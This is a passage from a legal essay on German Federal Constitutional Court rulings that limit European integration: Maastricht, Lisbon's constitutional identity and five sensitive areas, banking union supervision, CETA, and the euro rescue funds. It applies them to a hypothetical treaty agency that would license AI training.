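An international body must also not be able to extend its own powers. German lawyers call the power to do so *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to decide on one's own competence. Brunner saw such a power in Article F(3) of the treaty, under which the Union was to provide itself with the means necessary to attain its objectives. Read literally, this would have let the Union raise money or create powers whenever its objectives required them, and the judges agreed that such a clause would be unconstitutional.

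The court avoided that result by reading the clause as a statement of political intent. Unlike the treaty's real grants of power, the clause named no institution that could act and laid down no procedure or majority. Reading it as a grant of power would also have made the carefully limited powers elsewhere in the treaty pointless. The German government, the other member states and the Commission all shared the court's reading. The court then made this reading a condition of Germany's consent. If the EU ever used the clause as a source of new powers, the resulting acts would have no force in Germany. The court also warned more generally that the Community's institutions must not interpret their powers so generously that they in effect extend the treaty.

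Germany ratified the Maastricht Treaty on the day of the judgment, and the treaty entered into force on 1 November 1993, according to *Constitutional Reservations against Maastricht Dismissed* (German History in Documents and Images, 1993).

Treaty drafters have since looked for ways to adapt a treaty without sending every change through ratification. The Federal Constitutional Court allowed this within limits in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) on the Lisbon Treaty. The treaty let governments change some voting rules and procedures by decision. Where it defined the subject of the change precisely enough, the court did not require a new statute, but the Bundestag still had to take part in another suitable way. The court blocked ratification until parliament had passed a better law on its participation.

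### A people, and a complaint for everyone

Joseph Weiler, a scholar of EU law, made the best-known criticism of the Maastricht judgment in *Does Europe Need a Constitution?* (1995). In his reading, the judges saw a people as a community that exists before its state and is united by language, culture and descent. Europe has no such people, so on this view the European Parliament can never provide full democratic legitimation. Weiler objected that citizens can also form a political community through shared rights, duties and values, and that a person can belong to a national and a European community at once.

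One passage gives him good grounds, since the judges wrote there that each people needs room to express what unites it, "relatively homogeneously", in spirit, society and politics. But for this they cited Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist of the Weimar period whose essay was about social homogeneity. The conditions for democracy they listed elsewhere are not ethnic either: free debate between social forces, a public opinion, decision-making that citizens can follow, and the chance to address those in power in one's own language. They expected these conditions could develop in the EU over time.

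Weiler's criticism therefore weakens that passage more than the whole argument. The Bundestag would need to keep substantial tasks even if a people were only the citizens who elect it. His alternative also helps little with a worldwide body, which has no directly elected parliament and must get its legitimation through the member states on either view.

The objection that any citizen can now challenge a statute has also come up in later cases. *Oops we do it again*, a SAFE Finance Blog post on the suits against the banking union, called the court's doctrine "fertile soil" for such challenges, since complainants can easily present a step toward integration as a loss to voters.

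The judges have replied that the right is narrow. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 July 2019* (2019), on the banking union, they held that voters cannot use Article 38 to have a majority's decisions reviewed for general lawfulness. The article protects voters only against structural changes that touch the core of democracy, which may occur when parliament transfers sovereign powers. In practice this restriction is weak, because the court often has to examine a transfer closely before it can say whether the transfer affects that core.

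The Maastricht complainants lost but still influenced the law, because the German judges formally rejected their challenge while using the reasons for the judgment to set limits on integration. BloombergQuint's *German Judges Reopen Old Wounds Over Scope of ECB Powers* said in 2019 that the judges had done the same in every challenge so far, which is slightly overstated because the Lisbon complainants won in part.

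As with the patent court, however, it is hard to name a better applicant, because the government and nearly all of parliament supported the Maastricht Treaty.

### The central bank as a narrow exception

The plan for an independent European Central Bank did not fit easily with the court's argument. Neither governments nor parliaments may instruct the bank, and no legislature can change its mandate without a treaty amendment. The judges conceded that voters would lose almost all influence over monetary policy, which affects public finances and the value of everyone's savings.

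The judges accepted the arrangement for two reasons. First, parliament had amended Article 88 of the Basic Law in December 1992 so that the tasks of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, could pass to a European central bank that was independent and committed above all to price stability. The amendment could not be enough by itself, because amendments may not violate the eternity clause. Second, the judges relied on a substantive justification. Politicians who want to be re-elected are tempted to loosen monetary policy, whereas German experience and economic research suggested that an independent bank protects the currency better. A stable currency in turn supports the budget that parliament decides.

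The Federal Constitutional Court added that this justification could not be extended to other policy areas. Taken literally, this would have barred Germany from joining any other international body with comparable independence. When the EU gave the central bank a new task, the court had to decide how literally to apply this restriction.

### Bank supervisors and the lowered level of legitimation

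After the financial crisis, the EU introduced a common system of bank supervision. A 2013 regulation made the European Central Bank the direct supervisor of the euro area's most significant banks, with national authorities supervising the rest. A 2014 regulation created the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that plans and directs the winding-up of failing banks. Both regulations also made the national authorities independent when they carry out these tasks. In Germany, this changed the position of BaFin, the financial supervisor, which until then had to follow the finance ministry's instructions.

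A group of complainants, most of them professors, argued that the EU had exceeded its powers and removed bank supervision from democratic control. The court rejected their complaints on 30 July 2019, but it set out at length what the Basic Law requires of independent bodies.

Under the ordinary German model, a chain of responsibility connects officials to voters. Voters elect parliament, parliament chooses the chancellor and passes the laws that bind the administration, and ministers appoint and instruct officials. A body that takes no instructions breaks this chain at one point. The court calls this a drop in influence, and it lowers the level of democratic legitimation. According to the court, the Basic Law permits this only with a specific justification, and other forms of control may have to compensate for the loss.

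The court named several forms of control that can compensate:

- effective review by courts;
- special rights of parliament to oversee the body;
- duties to report and give account, which must put the political institutions in a position to amend the body's legal basis.

Some tasks are so politically significant that a government must remain responsible for them, whatever other safeguards compensate for a loss of control. The judges declined to list these tasks, saying that it depends on the case. They concluded that the Basic Law does not rule out independent EU agencies in principle, but that the practice "remains precarious" in light of the principle of democracy.

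The test gave mixed results for the European Central Bank (ECB) as supervisor. Banks can challenge its decisions before the EU courts, and national courts protect them when inspectors enter their premises. The ECB reports to the European Parliament and the Council, and sends its annual supervision report to the national parliaments, which may put written questions to it and invite a member of its supervisory board for a discussion. The Federal Constitutional Court said that the reporting duties to EU institutions cannot make up for the lost influence. But they let the EU legislature judge whether the system works and amend or abolish it if it does not, so the legislature keeps the final say.

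The judges found it harder to accept BaFin's independence, which in their view was clearly in tension with popular sovereignty. They upheld it because it served to protect supervision from political pressure and from the banks, because German courts can review BaFin's decisions in full, and because the Bundestag has special rights to information.

The Federal Constitutional Court also had considerable doubts about whether the EU treaties allowed the EU to create the Single Resolution Board. It let the Board stand because it saw no manifest excess of powers as long as the Board keeps strictly to its assigned tasks. The headline of the court's press release, *If interpreted strictly, the framework for the European Banking Union* (2019), includes the same condition.

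In 1993 the court treated the independent central bank as an exception limited to monetary policy. In 2019 it treated the bank as the best-established example of a body that passes a general test, which other bodies can also pass if there is a good enough reason for their independence and they are subject to enough controls. This loosened the requirements considerably, although the court presented the two rulings as consistent.

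Part of this test would be harder for a treaty body outside the EU to meet. The EU can amend a regulation through its usual legislative procedures, whereas changing a treaty normally requires the consent of its parties. No single parliament could therefore correct an international agency's mandate, although it could press its government to leave. This suggests that a right to withdraw, a review date or an expiry date would matter more in such a treaty, but the court has not ruled on this. It has said that German institutions' duty to monitor a body after transferring powers to it also covers international organisations, and that this duty is stricter where the body's democratic legitimation is weak.

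### Whether expertise can replace a vote

Some political scientists think the court recognises too few sources of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy based on citizens' participation and legitimacy based on solving their problems effectively. Giandomenico Majone argued that independent regulators can keep long-term promises that elected politicians tend to break, and that regulators' expertise, narrow mandate and duty to give reasons make them legitimate enough. On this view, letting a minister overrule a bank supervisor makes supervision worse without making it meaningfully more democratic.

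The court partly agrees with them. It treats expertise and protection from pressure as reasons for accepting less democratic control, but not as substitutes for it. Keeping some democratic control helps in practice because people can disagree about what counts as a good result. Price stability is a fairly clear goal, and economists had decades of evidence on independent central banks. Bank supervisors have much wider discretion, and a decision to close a bank also determines who bears the losses. The *Case for intraexecutive accountability in the banking union* calls such discretionary decisions politically salient and argues for accountability within the executive.

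An agency that licenses AI training would resemble the central bank less than a bank supervisor does. It would have no article of the Basic Law to support it and no record of results, and refusing a licence would involve judging how much risk a society should accept in return for the technology's benefits. Technical knowledge can inform that judgement but cannot settle it. A German court would therefore probably look closely at how much of the judgement was made in the treaty and how much was left to the board.

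### Committees and tribunals under CETA

CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada, raised the problem of a body that can develop its own treaty. Its Joint Committee, chaired by Canada's trade minister and the EU's trade commissioner, can take binding decisions, amend some annexes and protocols, and issue interpretations that bind the agreement's investment tribunals. The EU and Canada must both agree to each decision, but the member states have no guaranteed seats, so the committee could in principle decide something that Germany opposed.

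In 2016 well over 100,000 people joined complaints to stop the German government from approving the signature of CETA and its provisional application, under which parts of a treaty take effect before every party has ratified it. The Federal Constitutional Court refused an injunction on 13 October 2016. It compared the possible harm on each side and concluded that blocking the agreement could permanently damage the EU's standing as a negotiating partner, while suitable precautions could contain the risk of letting it proceed.

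The court imposed three such precautions. Provisional application could cover only matters that undoubtedly fell within the EU's powers, which excluded the investment tribunals. The government had to ensure that the Joint Committee's decisions had sufficient democratic legitimation, and the judges suggested that the EU should agree to them only after a unanimous vote in the Council. Germany also had to be able to end provisional application on its own if the court later found the agreement unconstitutional. The governments recorded declarations to this effect when they signed CETA that month, and most of the agreement has applied since September 2017.

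In its final ruling of 9 February 2022, the court ruled against the complainants. It held that the Council's decision on provisional application neither exceeded the EU's powers nor affected constitutional identity, given the limited scope of that application and the safeguards of 2016. It did not decide whether the committees and tribunals would be acceptable once the whole agreement was in force. The Bundestag approved CETA in December 2022.

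Patrick Costello, a Green member of the Irish parliament, challenged the tribunals on different grounds. Under CETA, a Canadian investor can claim compensation from a host state before a tribunal outside that state's court system. The tribunal cannot annul a law, but its award is binding. Ireland's Arbitration Act 2010 would have obliged Irish courts to enforce such awards with almost no power to refuse. In November 2022 the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that Ireland could not ratify CETA under the law as it stood, because the constitution entrusts the administration of justice to Irish courts.

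A larger majority of the judges also suggested that Parliament could amend the Arbitration Act to let the High Court refuse to enforce an award that would materially compromise Ireland's constitutional identity or the autonomy of EU law. This would require neither a referendum nor a change to the treaty. The German safeguards also left the text of CETA unchanged and added a check on the European side. Such a check allows a government to ratify first and face a conflict with the other party only if an extreme case arises, although a state that refuses to enforce a binding award may still be in breach of the treaty. The Irish government published an outline of the amending bill in 2025, but Ireland had not ratified CETA by the end of that year.

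## Constitutional identity: the Lisbon judgment and functions reserved to the state

The constitutional identity standard that German judges applied to CETA took its present form in their judgment of 30 June 2009 on the Treaty of Lisbon (case 2 BvE 2/08). The treaty, drafted after French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed European constitution, gave the EU wider powers over criminal justice, trade and investment, and let governments decide more matters by majority vote. The challengers, who included 53 members of the Bundestag, argued mainly that the treaty would replace the German people as the source of democratic authority. The judges disagreed and upheld the German act approving the treaty. They were unanimous on the result and split seven to one on the reasons. But they also set out which decisions a democratic state must keep largely under its own control.

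### What the eternity clause protects

The Federal Constitutional Court equated constitutional identity with the core that the eternity clause protects (paragraph 208). That core includes the republican form of government and as much of each essential fundamental right as human dignity requires (paragraph 217).

The judges held that the protected core cannot be weighed against other constitutional principles or public interests (paragraph 216). In their view, the people who adopted the Basic Law gave parliament and government no mandate to replace its foundations. For instance, parliament could not take Germany into a European federal state by passing an approval act, even unanimously. That would require a direct decision by the German people (paragraphs 228 and 263).

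Article 4(2) of the EU Treaty contains a similar guarantee, which requires the Union to respect its members' "national identities". The German court wrote that the two guarantees "go hand in hand" (paragraph 240), but they are different rules. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg interprets Article 4(2) and weighs national identity against the aims of EU law. In 2010, it accepted Austria's ban on noble titles as part of Austria's national identity, but still asked whether the ban was proportionate. The German court interprets the eternity clause itself and allows no weighing. It drew this distinction explicitly in 2014, when it sent its first questions to Luxembourg. Article 4(2) also binds only the EU, so Germany could not invoke it against a worldwide organisation it joined, whereas the eternity clause limits every German approval act.

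### The five areas

Democracy belongs to the protected core, so the judges had to consider what an elected parliament must still be able to decide. In paragraph 252 they named five areas that people have long regarded as particularly sensitive for democratic self-government. (The official English translation has "crucial" where the German has *besonders sensibel*.)

The first is **criminal law** (paragraph 253). A conviction expresses moral condemnation, and societies disagree about what deserves it. The Lisbon Treaty allowed the EU to set minimum rules on serious cross-border crimes and to require criminal penalties in any field where it had already harmonised national law. The judges described this second power as potentially limitless and accepted it only on a narrow reading, under which it must be clear that the EU's rules are going unenforced and that only criminal penalties would help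 (paragraphs 361 and 362).

The next function is **police and military force**, although paragraphs 254 and 255 discuss only the armed forces. The Bundestag must consent to each armed deployment abroad, and a treaty cannot remove this requirement. The constitution also bars Germany from agreeing to a treaty change that would let an EU majority deploy German soldiers (paragraph 391). Joint headquarters, pooled forces and shared arms purchases are permissible.

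On taxes and spending, the judges held that an international body may not substantially determine the type and amount of levies that citizens pay (paragraph 256). They later based their euro rescue rulings on this paragraph.

**Social conditions** (paragraphs 257 to 259) include the minimum income that human dignity requires. Securing it must remain primarily a task of the member states. The judges found no sign that the EU's market rules would leave Germany unable to run its own welfare policy, as some challengers feared. They noted that the Court of Justice had accepted protecting workers and the finances of social insurance as grounds for restricting market freedoms, and had recognised a European right to strike.

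The entry on **culture** (paragraph 260) covers schools, family law, language, parts of the media, and the status of churches and other religious communities. The judges reasoned that decisions on these subjects depend on traditions and beliefs that a political community has developed. The treaty covered family law only in cross-border cases, where the governments had to be unanimous.

### A ban or a demand for restraint

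In the Lisbon judgment, the judges held that a state need not keep any fixed amount or particular types of sovereign powers, and they accepted that a political union may reach into the traditional core of those powers (paragraph 248). On sensitive subjects, they said a transfer should go no further than cross-border coordination requires (paragraph 251). Paragraph 252 looks like a list of powers that Germany may not transfer only when it is read without these passages. The judges let the Treaty of Lisbon stand even though it transferred powers over criminal law.

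The judges also refused to measure integration by the number of German statutes that EU law has influenced. They held that this number is irrelevant as long as Germany keeps substantial room to shape the central areas of life (paragraph 351). This reasoning rejected the argument from percentages that Manfred Brunner had made against the Maastricht Treaty.

The list therefore mainly requires transfers to be narrow and specifically justified, and no area on it belongs to constitutional identity in its entirety. A few prohibitions within these areas are absolute. Germany may not give up the Bundestag's decision on sending soldiers into action or its overall responsibility for the budget, and it may not let anyone be punished without guilt. For other transfers in these areas, governments must show that the problem crosses borders and that a smaller transfer would not solve it.

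### Parliament's continuing responsibility

Parliament also remains responsible for later changes that the Lisbon Treaty allows without the usual ratification, a duty the court called *Integrationsverantwortung* (responsibility for integration). The German minister or chancellor may agree to such a change at EU level only after parliament has consented. The form of parliament's consent depends on how well it could foresee the change when it approved the treaty.

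| Later step under the Lisbon Treaty | What Germany needs first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary treaty amendment | Statute |
| Simplified amendment of the 172 articles on internal policies, which may not add to the EU's powers | Statute |
| General bridging clause, for switching from unanimity to majority voting outside defence | Statute |
| Bridging clause for cross-border family law | Statute |
| Bridging clauses for other defined subjects, such as parts of environmental policy | Approval by the Bundestag, and by the Bundesrat where the rules on legislation require it |
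| Flexibility clause, for action towards an EU objective where the treaty provides no specific power | Statute each time |
| Additions to the list of serious cross-border crimes | Statute |
| Emergency brake on certain criminal-law and social-security proposals | Instruction from the Bundestag, and from the Bundesrat where the rules on legislation require it |

Using a bridging clause requires unanimity among governments, but the judges did not think Germany's power to refuse was enough, because a minister might not realise how many future vetoes a single vote would give away (paragraph 318). For the general clause and the one on family law, the treaty also gave each national parliament six months to object. The judges said that a right to object is weaker than ratification, and that parliament's silence cannot count as consent.

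For this reason, the court held that the law accompanying the approval act violated the right to vote. Although it was titled as a law to strengthen the rights of the Bundestag and Bundesrat, it mainly regulated how they could use the rights the treaty gave them. It did not require their prior consent to most of the steps in the table. In some fields the Bundestag could not object to a bridging decision if the Bundesrat disagreed. A 2006 agreement between the Bundestag and the government could not make up for these omissions, partly because its legal status was unclear. In September 2009 parliament passed the replacement the court had demanded, and Germany ratified the treaty the same month.

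Niedobitek (2009) doubted that this degree of parliamentary involvement was compatible with the Lisbon Treaty. The treaty leaves the decision to governments and gives parliaments, at most, a veto. But the court's requirements bind only the German representative, who was always free to say no. Other countries had similar rules, and the judges cited a British act of 2008 that required ministers to seek Parliament's approval for some of the same steps.

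The safeguard depends on Germany having a representative who takes instructions and can veto the decision. The example agency's technical board would decide by vote, and if its members were independent experts, none of them would answer to the Bundestag. A German court applying this reasoning to the agency would have to look for the protection in the treaty itself, perhaps in a minimum licensing threshold that the board could not go below. This inference draws on a judgment about the EU and assumes that the court would apply a comparable duty under Article 24.

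### An arrest warrant from Florence

In its 2009 Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court reserved identity review for itself, so that no other German court or authority could refuse to apply EU law on the ground of constitutional identity (paragraph 241). It first used this review to decide a case in its order of 15 December 2015 (2 BvR 2735/14), which concerned a European arrest warrant.

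In 1992, an appeal court in Florence sentenced the complainant, an American, in his absence to 30 years in prison for taking part in a criminal organisation and for importing and possessing cocaine. German authorities arrested him in 2014 on a European arrest warrant, a standard form on which one member state asks another to hand over a suspect or a convict. Under the EU rules, a court may refuse the handover if the person missed the trial, unless the form confirms one of four situations. The Florence prosecutors ticked the box for someone who will receive the judgment after the handover and can then obtain a retrial, or an appeal in which the court can re-examine the facts, but they left the deadline for applying blank.

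The man said he had never known about the trial. He argued that Italian appeal judges usually decide on the case file and would hear new evidence only if he could prove that he had not known about the trial. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf asked Florence for more information and then allowed the extradition, reasoning that new evidence was "in any case not impossible".

He could not rely on ordinary German fundamental rights, because the Court of Justice had held in *Melloni* (2013) that a member state may not add conditions from its own constitution to the four situations on the form. Only constitutional identity could protect him. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) include the central holding that the principle of individual guilt is part of that identity. The judges derived the principle from human dignity.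 A state may punish people only for what they are personally to blame for, and a court cannot establish blame fairly unless the accused has a real chance to put their side. German authorities therefore must not help another state punish someone who never had that chance.

Member states normally deserve trust, so German judges need not examine every request in detail. But if the person concerned presents concrete signs that the minimum standard is at risk, the judges must investigate, for example by commissioning an expert opinion on the foreign law. The Düsseldorf judges had investigated too little, so the constitutional court reversed their decision and sent the case back.

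The Constitutional Court did not set aside any EU law. In its view, the EU rules, properly read, also required a genuine re-examination of the facts, and the Düsseldorf court had misapplied them. The judges probably relied on constitutional identity partly for a procedural reason. A constitutional complaint must be based on a violation of a German basic right, and because EU law took precedence over the ordinary basic rights, the complaint could rest only on the protected core.

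According to *Awakenings* (Sarmiento, 2016), this was the first time the court applied identity review to a case fully covered by EU law. The judges also promised to protect human dignity "in every individual case", whereas for other fundamental rights they had long accepted the general level of protection in the EU. In return, they set a high threshold for complaints by requiring complainants to explain in detail how the act violates human dignity.

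In April 2016 the Court of Justice ruled in *Aranyosi* that judges must postpone a handover if the person faces a real risk of inhuman prison conditions. *Human Dignity, Identity Review of the European Arrest Warrant* (2016), a case note on this ruling and the German order, presents the Court of Justice as a "listener" in a dialogue between courts. The German order may have had some influence, but the Court of Justice received the first of the *Aranyosi* cases before the German judges had decided theirs.

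### Where the list comes from

Identity review of this kind rests on human dignity, which the eternity clause expressly protects. The five areas have much less support in the text. Neither Article 23 nor Article 79(3) mentions schools, criminal codes or family law. The judges introduced the list by asserting that these matters had always been considered crucial. The scholars Daniel Halberstam and Christoph Möllers objected that the court had taken the list from a theory of the state rather than from the constitution. Ingolf Pernice, who had represented the Bundestag in the case, was another prominent critic.

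The list's omissions support their objection. Issuing money and controlling foreign trade are also classic functions of a state, but Germany had already handed both to the EU. The judges' selection looks rather like a list of functions that were still mostly national in 2009. Some entries have a stronger basis than others, however. The Bundestag's control over military deployments had been settled case law since 1994, and the minimum income follows from human dignity. The entry on culture depends most heavily on the judges' own view of how political communities form.

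The article *Lisbon Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* credits the judgment with clarifying the limits on transfers, but denies that the court's criteria can produce a set of inalienable powers recognised across the Union. Germany's partners in a treaty negotiation therefore have no particular reason to accept the German list as a common standard.

Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the court, was more sympathetic. His *Defending Sovereign Statehood Against Transforming the Union into a State* (2009) treated the judgment as a defence against the EU gradually becoming a state. If that was the judges' main concern, they needed only a warning sign for the point at which many small transfers, each acceptable on its own, would add up to a federation that voters had never chosen, rather than a complete definition of statehood. This reading explains better than the critics do why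 the court banned so little outright. It also makes the list less threatening to an organisation with a single task, which is nowhere near becoming a state.

In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court defended identity review at length, arguing that Article 4(2) already accommodates it, that the court would use the power with restraint, and that the highest courts of most other member states also recognise constitutional limits on the precedence of EU law. It cited decisions from ten countries, including France, Italy, Spain and Poland. These decisions are a good answer to the charge that German judges were acting alone, although courts in Warsaw and Budapest have since made more political identity claims. They do not explain where the five areas come from. In its later identity cases the court has relied mainly on human dignity and parliament's control of the budget, which are easier to derive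 from the eternity clause.

### Technology with a security side

The regulation of technology is not on the list, but a technology used by both hospitals and armies involves several subjects that are. The judgment contains no rule for such mixed cases, so how the court would treat them has to be inferred from how it handled related subjects.

Transferring economic powers should cause little difficulty. In paragraphs 370 to 376, the judges accepted that the EU alone would conclude world trade agreements, even though such agreements can fundamentally change a country's internal order. They insisted only that Germany remain a member of the World Trade Organization and be present, legally and diplomatically, when governments debate the basic questions. If Germany may give up that much control over trade, it can probably let an international body set standards for computer chips or AI models and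 license companies to use them.

A power can be transferable even if it serves a security purpose. The absolute prohibition covers the decision to send soldiers into action, and the judges expressly allowed joint command and procurement. Refusing a company permission to train an AI model is not a military deployment, even if an army might have used the model. A power to tell the Bundeswehr which systems it may use during an operation would come much closer to what the judgment prohibits.

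Enforcement is likely to raise the harder questions. If inspectors call on German police when a company refuses them entry, the state keeps its monopoly on force. Giving inspectors their own power to force entry would need a much stronger justification.

Criminal penalties are a less obvious problem. If the Bundestag made it a crime to start a training run without the example agency's licence, the agency's board would widen that offence whenever it lowered the threshold. People could then go to prison for conduct that had been legal when parliament voted. The Federal Constitutional Court required a new statute before the EU could add to its list of cross-border crimes (paragraph 363). By the same reasoning, it might let a lower threshold apply to licences at once, but to criminal penalties only after the Bundestag had approved it.

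## Budget autonomy: the euro-rescue rulings

Within a year of the Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court again faced a dispute over taxes and spending, one of the five areas in that judgment. In May 2010 the Bundestag voted twice to guarantee loans to euro countries that could no longer borrow affordably. The guarantees transferred no sovereign powers, but opponents argued that they could still leave the Bundestag with too little to decide, because any money paid out under them would be unavailable for other spending.

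### Why a debt can affect the right to vote

The court requires the Bundestag to keep "overall budgetary responsibility". The Bundestag must itself make the basic decisions on state revenue and spending, including international commitments, and must answer to voters for them.

In its judgment on the May 2010 guarantees, the Federal Constitutional Court (2011) derived this responsibility from the right to vote. Most government action costs money, so the budget reflects a government's policy as a whole, and parliament's budget debate serves as a general debate on policy. Voters who elect a new majority expect it to be able to set different priorities. If an earlier parliament has left the main spending decisions to others, the new majority can only fund what they decide, and the election has changed little. The court therefore protects future Bundestags as well as the present one, and it counts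 this responsibility as part of constitutional identity.

Voters had been able to challenge transfers of powers since the Maastricht judgment. This reasoning let them also challenge guarantees given under international agreements, because a large enough liability may have the same effect as a transfer. Ordinary state guarantees remained outside the rule, which concerned guarantees where the conduct of other states alone decides when Germany has to pay. One of the eight judges voted against admitting the complaints.

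Parliaments often bind their successors, and since 2009 the Basic Law has strictly limited government borrowing. The court found such a limit compatible with parliament's budget autonomy because it restricts current choices to preserve future ones, and held that Germany may also accept one by treaty. The judges therefore readily approved the Fiscal Compact, a 2012 treaty on national deficits that largely repeated rules Germany already had.

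### Greece and the first rescue fund

The euro countries offered Greece loans of up to €80 billion, and the International Monetary Fund was to add €30 billion. KfW, a state-owned German development bank, lent Germany's share of €22.4 billion, and the federal government guaranteed the loans.

Two weeks later the Bundestag approved a much larger commitment, to the European Financial Stability Facility. This company under Luxembourg law was to borrow on the markets and lend to euro countries in difficulty, backed by €440 billion in guarantees from its members. The Bundestag authorised German guarantees of €123 billion, which could rise by 20 per cent to €147.6 billion. Germany could lose about €170 billion on these guarantees and the Greek loans combined, well over half of a year's federal budget.

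Five complainants, most of them professors, and Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, asked the court to stop both measures. It rejected their complaints on 7 September 2011. The judges said they would intervene over the amount only if a commitment manifestly overstepped extreme limits, so that budget autonomy failed in practice for a considerable time rather than merely being restricted. The court accepted the legislature's view that Germany could absorb even a total loss through higher revenue, spending cuts and long-term bonds. The judges named no maximum sum, as the Bundestag pointed out in a note on the ruling.

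The judges were stricter about procedure. The statute on the rescue fund limited the amount and purpose of Germany's guarantees and the period in which it could give them. But before giving a guarantee, the government only had to "endeavour" to reach agreement with the Bundestag's budget committee. The judges held that this left parliament too little influence. They read the clause as requiring the committee's prior consent, except in urgent cases, and so avoided annulling it. *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts* (Breidthardt, 2011) reported that the ruling might slow aid to countries in crisis, and that the court had warned against treating the ruling as a "blank cheque" for later rescues.

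### Nine members in place of the whole Bundestag

In autumn 2011 the euro countries gave the rescue fund more flexible instruments, including the power to buy government bonds. Some decisions now had to be quick or secret, so the Bundestag allowed a panel of nine members of its budget committee to take them on its behalf. Two Social Democrats, Peter Danckert and Swen Schulz, objected that this deprived them and about 600 other members of their vote.

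The court largely agreed with them on 28 February 2012. It let the panel decide only on purchases of bonds from investors on the open market, where advance publicity could defeat the purpose.

The judges relied on this ruling later the same year when they considered who must decide on a permanent fund. The full Bundestag must vote on every large aid measure and on the basic rules for using the money. The budget committee may take minor decisions and decisions whose content the full chamber has already largely settled.

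### The European Stability Mechanism

The permanent fund was the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which 17 euro countries created by treaty in February 2012. Members paid in €80 billion of its €700 billion capital and promised the rest on demand. Germany held 27.1464 per cent of the shares, so its part was €190,024,800,000. It had to pay in €21.7 billion of this and keep the other €168.3 billion available.

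In summer 2012 several groups of complainants and the Left party's parliamentary group asked the court to stop the President from signing the approval act. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) refused on 12 September, but ruled that Germany could ratify only if it first secured two points under international law.

The first concerned the limit on Germany's liability. Article 8(5) of the treaty limited each member's liability "in all circumstances" to its portion of the capital. But under Article 25(2), if a member failed to pay its share of a capital call, the fund would demand more from all members, and this article did not repeat the limit. The judges thought the limit probably applied there too, because otherwise it would serve no purpose. They also recognized the opposing argument that the extra payment was only an advance Germany could claim back, and that the fund had to remain able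 to pay its creditors in an emergency.

If the fund calls in all €620 billion, members holding a fraction *d* of the shares cannot pay, and the others cover the shortfall in proportion to their own shares, Germany's part of the call rises from 27.1464 per cent to 27.1464 / (1 − *d*) per cent.

| Shares of the members that cannot pay | Germany's total without a cap | Germany's total with the cap |
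|---|---|---|
| None | €190.0 billion | €190.0 billion |
| 30 per cent, roughly Italy and Spain together | €262.2 billion | €190.0 billion |
| 50 per cent | €358.3 billion | €190.0 billion |

Without the cap, the amount Germany owes depends on how many other countries default, which the Bundestag can neither predict nor control. With the cap, defaults leave the fund short instead, by €186 billion if the defaulting members hold 30 per cent of the shares. Its members could then raise the capital only unanimously, and under German law the German representative could not agree until parliament had passed a statute.

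Under the other condition, Germany had to ensure that the treaty's confidentiality rules would not prevent the government from informing both chambers of parliament. The treaty made the fund's documents inviolable and bound its staff to secrecy, without mentioning an exception for national parliaments. The judges held that a parliament cannot take responsibility for spending if it does not know the facts.

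Germany also had to make clear that it would not be bound by the treaty if its reservation on these points proved ineffective. On 26 September, representatives of all the members agreed on a declaration, which the Federal Constitutional Court quoted in its final judgment. They confirmed that no provision could raise a member's payments above its share of the capital without its representative's agreement, and that the secrecy rules did not prevent parliaments from being comprehensively informed. They called both points "an essential basis" for their consent to the treaty. Germany ratified the treaty the next day.

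The complainants also objected that the treaty had no exit clause and so tied Germany to the fund permanently. The judges thought Germany did not need a special right to leave, because any new liability above the cap would require another decision by the Bundestag.

Germany still had no veto over some of the fund's calls for capital. The managing director could demand capital within seven days to prevent a default, and the board of directors could call it in by simple majority to cover losses. The judges accepted this because such calls would mostly result from earlier loans, and the finance ministers had to approve each loan programme unanimously. The German minister had to vote against a programme unless the Bundestag had agreed to it.

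This control would fail if Germany lost its vote. A member that did not pay a capital call in full and on time lost all its voting rights until it had paid, and the fund could then approve new loans without it. The judges therefore said that Germany must always pay, even if the government thought a demand was wrong, and dispute it afterwards. In the final judgment of 18 March 2014, the court required the legislature to budget at all times for full and timely payment. The Bundestag thus keeps its influence over future loans partly by giving up any real choice about capital calls resulting from earlier ones.

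Germany's Constitutional Court separated out the complaints about the European Central Bank's bond purchases, which it treated as a dispute about the bank's powers. Its final judgment rejected the remaining challenges. In the ESM's *Klaus Regling welcomes German Constitutional Court's ruling* (2014), Regling, the fund's managing director, welcomed the judgment as confirmation of the 2012 decision.

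### Strict on form, lenient on size

The rulings on Greece and the two rescue funds produced a test for financial commitments that Germany makes by treaty:

- The Bundestag may not accept an open-ended or automatic liability that escapes its control once it has begun.
- It may not join a permanent mechanism that makes Germany liable for other states' free decisions, above all where the cost is hard to calculate. It must approve each large aid measure individually.
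- After approving the money, it must keep sufficient influence over how the recipients use it.
- It has wide discretion in judging how much Germany can bear and how likely it is that Germany will have to pay.

In 2012 the court applied the last point to all of Germany's euro-rescue risks together, including those from its participation in the central bank system and the International Monetary Fund. The Greek loans and the two rescue funds alone exposed Germany to possible losses of more than a year's federal spending. Economists disagreed sharply about whether this was manageable, and the court held that it could not overrule parliament's assessment unless parliament was evidently wrong.

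As a result, a very large commitment with a fixed ceiling is easier to defend than a smaller one without a ceiling. But the test applies only to burdens large enough to matter for the budget as a whole. Ordinary membership fees, probably including any an AI agency would charge, rarely come near that level.

### The EU recovery fund

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the EU borrowed on a large scale for the first time to pay for grants to its members. A 2020 decision on the EU's revenue allowed the Commission to borrow up to €750 billion in 2018 prices, of which €390 billion was for spending and €360 billion for loans to member states. The borrowing had to end in 2026, and the EU must repay everything by the end of 2058. Member states repay the loans they received, and the EU repays the rest from its budget, to which Germany is the largest contributor.

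If the EU budget could not cover a payment, the Commission could ask all members for cash. If some failed to pay, it could ask the others for more, as with the ESM. The decision limited the total it could call from a state in any one year to the equivalent of 0.6 per cent of national income, which for Germany was a little over €20 billion.

The economist Bernd Lucke and more than 2,000 others challenged the German approval act. In March 2021 the court ordered the President not to sign it, but lifted the ban three weeks later. On 6 December 2022 it rejected the complaints. According to Agence Europe's *German Constitutional Court finds no fault with Next Generation EU Recovery Plan* (2022), the judges held that the borrowing did not impair the Bundestag's overall budgetary responsibility.

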